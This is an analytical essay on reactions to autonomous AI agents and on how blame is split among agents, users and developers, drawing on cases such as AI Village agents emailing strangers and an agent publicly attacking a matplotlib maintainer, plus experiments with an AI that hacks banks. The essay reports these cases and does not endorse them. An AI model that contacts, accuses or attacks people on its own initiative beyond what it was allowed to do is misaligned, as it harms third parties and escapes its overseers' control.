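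P10 had programmed when the agent would act but left open what it would do. She could therefore know that a timer had started the agent and still be right that it chose to look up the school, in the sense that the model selected that search from many possible activities.

She went further when she said the school "mattered so much to him". Nothing known about how the agent works supports that claim. A model with her remark in its memory could pick the search because the remark stood out in the text, without caring about her or the school. Feng and colleagues connect her view with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means interpreting a system's behaviour as if it had aims. People can usefully do this without settling whether the aims are real.

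Other participants distinguished what they believed from what they experienced. P1 said she knew AI has no consciousness, but that her agent felt more like a being with a soul. P2 valued an independent personality in an AI partner even though it might be simulated. Both accounts fit Clark and Fischer's comparison of robots with puppets.

The women's wish for independent partners also affected other people. P10 worked hard to connect an email tool so that her agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. She saw this as respecting the agent's privacy, but it meant that pen pals received emails no person had reviewed, which is what Willison objected to in the AI Village. Feng and colleagues do not describe what the pen pals knew or had agreed to. They recommend that users always be able to inspect messages that agents send to third parties, even if they choose not to read an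 agent's diary. P9, who rarely interfered with her agent's writing, stepped in when it revealed her occupation in a forum post.

### Consent, relationship and stakes

The three cases differ in several ways at once.

| | AI Village emails | Attack on Shambaugh | Companion's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the person agreed to it? | No | No, though the project accepted code from the public | Yes, by setting up wake-ups and tools |
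| Prior relationship | None | One rejected contribution | A sustained romantic relationship |
| What was at stake | A few minutes' attention | Public reputation | Little beyond the user's feelings |
| Known reactions | Several complaints, one warm reply | Alarm | Deeply moved |

The attack caused more alarm than the emails because more was at stake, but that doesn't explain why a thank-you that took a minute to read made people angry. The number of emails may matter more than the time each one takes to read. Hickey predicts in his letter that agents will flood every means of communication, so one email may have seemed like the first of many.

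Consent better explains the difference between the emails and the companion's search. It also fits an earlier episode that Schiavo describes in *PRIMARY HOPE*. Schiavo volunteered to help AI Village agents with an event they were organising, out of curiosity, with only a vague knowledge of the project and no prior relationship with its agents. But consent was not necessary for a good reaction, since the chair-caner replied warmly to an unsolicited email.

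A prior relationship can give an unprompted act its meaning. The search moved P10 because it referred to something she had told the agent. The email to Pike was also full of personal details, but the agent had gathered them from public sources to complete a task. Feng and colleagues note that an assistant's unwanted reminder can be dismissed as unhelpful, whereas a companion's "thinking of you" message isn't meant to be useful. A thank-you isn't meant to be useful either, so a recipient who sees no relationship behind it has little else to value.

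These explanations are hard to separate because the recipients also differed in their attitudes to AI. Pike and Hickey already objected strongly to the industry. The ten women had chosen to spend months turning AI into partners, and Feng and colleagues recruited them because they had sustained those relationships. Pike might therefore have disliked a greeting even from a companion he had talked to for a year, and P10 might have enjoyed an email from the AI Village.

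The cases also don't show how common any reaction is. The complaints became known because famous programmers made them publicly or because the project published them. There were only a handful among hundreds of emails, and most recipients could have been pleased, indifferent or annoyed, or could have never seen the message. The cases cannot establish how much of the anger came from the agent's autonomy, because nobody sent a comparable group of programmers the same thanks after a person had chosen and approved it.

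In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, a controlled study of offers of help, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 working adults to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking ChatGPT or a colleague for help, while others imagined receiving an unsolicited offer. Unsolicited help threatened people's view of themselves as competent and independent more than help they had asked for. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or to use the assistant again. Help that people asked for was more threatening when it came from ChatGPT than when it came from a colleague.

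In another experiment with 571 people, the AI either offered unrequested help and waited, or supplied it automatically. People found both more threatening than help they had requested, with no significant difference between the two. With roughly 190 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, whether people had asked for the help seems to have mattered more than whether the AI waited for approval. An agent that emailed strangers to ask whether it might thank them could therefore be almost as unwelcome as one that thanked them without asking.

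The comparison is limited because participants only imagined the help, and because an offer of help, unlike praise for a lifetime's work, can imply that someone is struggling. Hurt pride is therefore an unlikely reason for Pike's anger. There appear to be no comparable experiments on unsolicited thanks, accusations or affection from agents.

After the complaints, the AI Village agents began building a website where people could request help. This avoids unsolicited contact, but it works better for help than for thanks, which lose much of their value when someone has to request them. Khadpe and colleagues similarly observe that people trust a colleague who thanks the cleaning staff unprompted, but doubt the warmth of a manager who does so only after a reminder from HR.

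## Who is blamed when an autonomous agent causes harm

Suppose the shop's agent confuses two customers and emails one of them an accusation of refund fraud, with a copy to her bank. The agent, the owner who installed it and the company that trained its model all helped to cause the harm, because each made a difference to whether it happened. Even a faulty printer can cause harm in this sense. Blame also involves a judgment of fault. Accountability is a duty, here perhaps to explain the email, withdraw the accusation and compensate the customer.

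The agent can't take on that duty, however much the customer blames it. It can write an explanation, but the explanation is new text and may not match what led to the email. Any compensation it pays is the owner's money. If the owner deletes the agent, he loses a tool, but the accusation stays on file at the customer's bank. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, point out that blaming an unfeeling machine can neither avenge a harm nor deter another. People seem partly aware of this. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots that had caused harm, but doubted that punishment would be effective or feasible.

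### Early experiments with robots

Long before language-model agents existed, Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, studied how people assign blame to robots that differ in autonomy and in transparency, which is how well people can tell why a robot does what it does. According to a summary in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people gave an autonomous robot more of the blame or credit for a result, even when its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the task. Transparency could plausibly increase or reduce the blame a robot receives, because an explanation might reveal that the robot had a better option and did not take it, or that somebody gave it a wrong address.

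Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan later asked people to read stories about workplace failures involving a human and a robot, then allocate blame among the human, the robot and the environment. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) gives the sample as 164 people. According to the study's abstract, which Inverse reprinted, humans generally received the most blame and the environment the least. Robots described as non-autonomous received almost as little blame as the environment, while those described as autonomous received almost as much as the human.

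A press release from NC State University goes further and states that participants "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous. The abstract doesn't support this, because the human still received slightly more blame on average. According to the release, the human in the stories operated the non-autonomous robot but only monitored the autonomous one, so the shift in blame may reflect the human's smaller role as much as the robot's autonomy.

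Dawtry and Callan avoided this problem by changing only a label. In one of their 24 accident stories, a metal rod impales a car worker in the shoulder. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that "a fabrication machine" was. Among 145 people, the robot label raised blame for the machine by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Blame for the manager responsible for safety differed by only 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), which is good evidence that the label did not reduce it.

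In experiments on blame, an agent's autonomy usually has a modest effect. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held autonomous agents more responsible than supervised ones, but whether the agent was a human, a robot or an AI program mattered far more. Partial eta-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors, was 0.01 for autonomy and 0.35 for the type of agent. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports a negative result from an attempt to change how autonomous an AI system seemed, but warns against concluding that autonomy does not affect blame.

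### An AI that hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado found much larger effects with stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. The AI had no name, face or personality in any version, so the results concern autonomy and not social cues. The table gives the average blame, out of 100, assigned to the AI and to its user, Henry Brown.

| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
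|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the means | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the means | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chooses the goal and the means | 73.2 | 49.4 |

People blamed the AI about 26 points more when it chose hacking than when the user ordered it. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no detectable difference to blame, but the margin of error was about 11 points for the AI and 13 for the user, so a moderate effect is still possible. If a shop owner gives an agent a harmless goal and the agent chooses to hack, people may therefore judge the agent much as if it had also chosen the goal.

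The 37-point fall in blame for the user is harder to interpret because his request also changes. In the first version he is "a malicious user" who orders the AI to break into accounts at a particular bank. In the second he only asks it to "generate money quickly". Participants may have blamed him less because he had not asked for a crime, rather than because the AI had more autonomy. A cleaner test would give him the same innocent request in both versions and vary whether the AI follows a fixed procedure or picks its own. The rise in blame for the AI is better evidence of an effect of autonomy, since the AI breaks into the same accounts each time.

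In the third version, the user gives the AI no instruction and only tells it about his political plans and his hope of raising money for a campaign. Participants still rated his blame at 49.4, perhaps because he was the only person in the story they could blame.

Blame also did not match perceived causation. When the user ordered the hack, participants blamed him almost twice as much as the AI, even though they thought the hack would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI.

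Carro and Lagnado write that they recruited 159 people for this study, but the groups had 54, 56 and 52 members, which makes 162. Their main statistical test also implies 162. They had planned for 53 people per group, or 159 in total, so 159 may be the target rather than the number they recruited. The discrepancy is too small to explain the main results. Even if three people in one group had given the most extreme answers possible, they would have moved its average by less than six points.

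### When the human follows the AI's orders

Carro and Lagnado then gave another 160 people stories with the roles reversed. In these, an AI either orders Henry Brown to hack the bank or tells him only to make money, and he does the hacking.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hack the bank" | Human | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| "Hack the bank" | AI | 57.3 | 87.1 |
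| "Make money" | Human | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| "Make money" | AI | 25.9 | 93.9 |

Obeying an order excused the AI much more than it excused the human. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because people think a human can refuse, while an AI has little choice. If so, the excuse may weaken as people get used to language models that refuse harmful requests. The groups compared were recruited separately and their average ages differed by about seven years, but that is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

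People also blamed the human more than the AI for choosing the crime freely. In Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), people blamed a robot less than a human in most conditions, but the difference was smaller. In a 198-person experiment in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, however, participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes that led to crashes. Perhaps blame depends on what people expect of a machine, and they hold it to a higher standard at tasks it is supposed to do better than humans.

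### A careless developer and an AI in two parts

The stories so far leave out the AI's developer. Carro and Lagnado added one who was at fault in both versions. In the version where the user orders the hack, the developer knows from security tests that the AI can suggest attacks on banks, but releases it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the user asks only for money, the developer hasn't tested the AI enough.

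| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, no developer mentioned | 86.7 | 47.4 | – |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User asks for money, no developer mentioned | 49.7 | 73.7 | – |
| User asks for money, developer tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

The developer received more blame than the AI in both versions. Mentioning the developer did not significantly reduce the AI's blame, but it reduced the user's by about 13 points when he had asked only for money (p = 0.044). The true effect may be larger, because in the version that mentioned the developer, the user also went grocery shopping and left the AI running, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously, and this should have raised his blame.

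These participants also separated blame from causation. When the user ordered the hack, they blamed him most, even though they put the chance that it would have happened without him at 59 out of 100, compared with 24 without the AI and 29 without the developer. Carro and Lagnado note that legal liability requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. By the participants' estimates, the user might therefore have been the hardest to hold liable.

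In a further study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool 79.3 points of blame, the model 69.9 and the user 28.2. In the story with an undivided AI, the user did exactly the same thing and received 49.7. Describing the AI as two components seems to have cut his blame by more than 20 points, although participants rated each party separately and could have left his score unchanged.

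How a company explains an accident can affect what people blame. Suppose the shop's owner tells the wrongly accused customer that "the planning model misread the record and the email tool sent the message". Even if this is true, it gives her two more things to blame, neither of which can compensate her. The participants also blamed the tool slightly more than the model (p = 0.039), although the model had directed it step by step. In many real agents, the tool is ordinary software that simply carries out the model's instructions.

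### Human-like faces and military rank

Social cues can change how much people blame an agent even when its autonomy stays the same. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) had 31 people guide aircraft to safety in a simple air-traffic game. An artificial teammate recommended routes, which participants could accept, reject or ignore. Half the teammates had a human face and a spoken greeting, and half had a machine-like picture and were silent. Each teammate had one, two or three stars to show its military rank, while the participant always had two. All six teammates made errors at the same rate.

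Participants blamed three-star human-like teammates more than one-star ones, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. One explained, "Expected more from 3-star agents." Averaged over all missions, a human-like appearance did not significantly change blame at any rank. In the hard missions, though, participants blamed the one-star human-like teammate 0.73 points less than the one-star machine-like one. Gall and Stanton conclude that people accept more of the blame themselves when working with low-ranked human-like agents. However, the questionnaire measured only how much participants blamed the teammate, so those who blamed it less might have blamed the difficulty of the mission rather than themselves.

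An agent's rank is its position in a hierarchy, which is separate from its autonomy, or how far it can act without approval. In the game, the participant decided whether to follow a teammate's advice, so a three-star teammate could do no more than a one-star teammate. A shop could likewise call its agent "Senior Customer Manager" and approve every email, or call it "Trainee" and let it write to anyone without approval.

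A high rank could still make an agent seem more autonomous, but Gall and Stanton did not measure this. Participants may not have noticed the intended difference in authority, because they gave nearly the same answers for all ranks when asked whether each teammate was a leader or a follower (p = 0.921). Gall and Stanton think people based these answers on performance. The human-like teammates also had different hair and eye colours, so some of the apparent effect of rank may have come from their appearance.

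### Perceiving a mind in the machine

Describing an AI's personality is a more direct way to make it seem human. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether this leads people to blame the AI more and the humans behind it less. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had mishandled vaccine distribution or censored important news. Some read that the AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. The others read about an unnamed program.

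The description raised average blame for the AI from 2.36 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale, without reducing blame for people. Average blame for the company rose from 5.63 to 6.04, but this difference was not significant.

The result differed when participants had to divide exactly 100 points. Joo gave 101 people a story about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. One version presented the AI as Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions.

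| Average share of responsibility | Plain AI | Tony |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| AI management team | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Programmer | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Company | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| Government | 11.2 | 11.1 |

The company's share fell by about 6 points. Part of this shift could be a product of the questionnaire, because the total was fixed and any extra points for the AI had to come from another party. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-values of 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company suggest, because Joo used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.09 for each. Even when presented as Tony, the AI received less than half of the company's share.

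Tony was described as both more human-like and more independent. Tony played the guitar, which is a social cue, and could make intentional decisions, which is closer to autonomy. The vaccine and news stories separated the two better because they added only personal details. Those details still made participants rate the AI as more capable of planning and deciding, which suggests that a name and a dog can raise perceived autonomy on their own.

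Joo's results help explain why Waytz and colleagues found the opposite with Iris, the self-driving car whose name and voice reduced the blame people placed on the vehicle and its makers. Another driver caused the crash in the Waytz study, whereas in Joo's stories the AI was at fault and a more capable mind gave it less excuse.

### Whether an agent shields the people behind it

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. If a machine learns and acts in ways that nobody can predict or control, it seems unfair to blame anyone for what it does. Joo is concerned about scapegoating, in which people use the gap to escape blame they deserve. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center offered only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians an early dose of Covid vaccine, and its leaders attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms". Protesters chanted against the algorithm,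 but some also carried signs saying they did not trust "them", so the explanation had not shifted all the blame from people.

The evidence that an autonomous agent reduces blame is strongest for the person who used to perform the act. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harm by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. People blamed drivers more than users of autonomous vehicles, and soldiers more than those who had handed their duties to a robot. As drivers and soldiers became less involved, people put more blame on manufacturers and technology executives.

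An agent's autonomy seems to do little to reduce blame for people whose duties stay the same. The safety manager in Dawtry and Callan's experiment had to keep workers safe whatever the machine was called. In another of their experiments, with 282 people, a military robot killed a teenage girl. A more sophisticated version of the robot received more blame (3.53 points compared with 2.95), but blame for the officer who ordered its use hardly changed (5.02 and 5.03). Blame for the technical operator fell from 4.90 to 4.73, which was not a significant change. Because the sophisticated version also needed less human oversight, the experiment is a useful test of whether autonomy excuses a commander.

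Henry Brown's grocery trip is a partial exception, because participants blamed him little even though he failed to supervise the AI. They may not have thought that someone who asks an AI for money has a duty to watch it, especially once they knew that the developer had neglected its own work. A business that lets an agent write to customers probably has a stronger duty, but these experiments didn't test that.

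Carro and Lagnado argue that their developer result contradicts the responsibility gap. It does contradict the prediction that people will stop blaming humans for what autonomous AI does, and it is what we would expect from Clark and Fischer's comparison of robots with puppets. But a study of opinion cannot settle whether the blame is fair, which is a matter of philosophical dispute. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes Tollon's view that AI does not weaken our ability to hold anyone responsible.

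The developer result also depends on participants having read that an official investigation found insufficient testing. But the shop's customer would know nothing about the tests her accuser's model had passed or failed. When the story omitted the developer, participants put more blame on the user. Developers may therefore be protected more by going unnoticed than by their agents' autonomy. Finding out whether people also blame a careful developer would take a different experiment.

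Blame can also spread among people until it is unclear who should act. In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, respondents judged who was responsible in stories where patients came to harm. The surgeon was named in 48.9% of responses when the robot left the decisions to the surgeon. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, 39.5% named the surgeon, 25.1% the manufacturer and 21.3% the hospital. The stories differed in more than the robot's autonomy, so autonomy may not explain the whole change. But if three parties can each blame the other two, an injured patient may wait a long time to learn who is responsible, even though nobody blames the robot.

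A human-like manner might make this worse by drawing blame towards the agent, but the evidence is limited. Joo found that the company received a smaller share of the blame only when the shares had to add up to 100. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that when a human and a machine had both acted autonomously, participants who blamed one more tended to blame the other less. The 628 participants mainly blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. No experiment appears to vary an agent's autonomy and its human-likeness separately and measure blame for its operator and developer.

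### Identifiable operators and records of actions

A harmed person needs to know whom to contact and needs evidence of what happened. The AI Village had known organisers and public logs, so recipients of its agents' emails could complain to someone, and Willison could trace an email to an agent's decision. In the matplotlib case, the agent's operator stayed anonymous and denied ordering the attack, and Shambaugh had no complete record to check that denial against. The operator's apology did not make them accountable, because nobody could require them to explain more or remove the post.

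Requiring an identifiable operator for every agent that writes to strangers would solve part of this problem. The accused customer could demand a correction without first working out whether the owner, the agent or the developer was at fault. Publishing the operator's name could invite harassment, so a hosting company could hold it and release it only after a credible complaint.

Identifying the person behind an agent can also lead people to blame the wrong person. For a time, people could post as any agent on Moltbook, so an agent's registered owner might have had nothing to do with a post. The bank-hacking studies also suggest that if the operator is the only person the customer can name, the operator will get some of the blame that a careless developer deserves. A rule about identifying operators should therefore also give investigators access to the developer's safety tests.

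Records are better evidence of who chose an act. A useful record would include the operator's instructions, the agent's permissions, the time of each action, and every change to the agent's settings, including who made it. For the matplotlib agent, such a record could have shown whether the operator requested the attack and who added the combative lines to the agent's personality file. Someone other than the operator would have to keep a copy, because the operator could edit the only one. The agent's own explanation can't replace the record because it may not match what happened.

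An accurate log can still mislead people who read too much into it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a planted dangerous command, and a log would record each approval. That would be evidence that the person could have stopped the command, but not that they had read or understood it. If a company treats the approval as proof of fault, its confirmation requests become a way to shift blame to users. A fairer log would also include what the person saw and how many requests they had already answered that day.

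Detailed records can compromise people's privacy. The shop's log would contain customers' complaints, and a companion agent's might contain letters that its user has chosen not to read. One compromise is to keep routine records briefly, and longer if somebody reports harm. This would not help people who learn of the harm after the records are deleted, such as a customer who discovers the fraud accusation a year later, when her bank refuses her a loan.

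People also need a rule for who should answer for an agent, because records can't establish that. They can set the rule before anything goes wrong. A shop could accept responsibility to its customers for every message its agent sends, and separately seek repayment from the developer if inadequate testing contributed to a mistake. The customer would then get a correction and compensation without waiting for the shop and the developer to agree on who was to blame.
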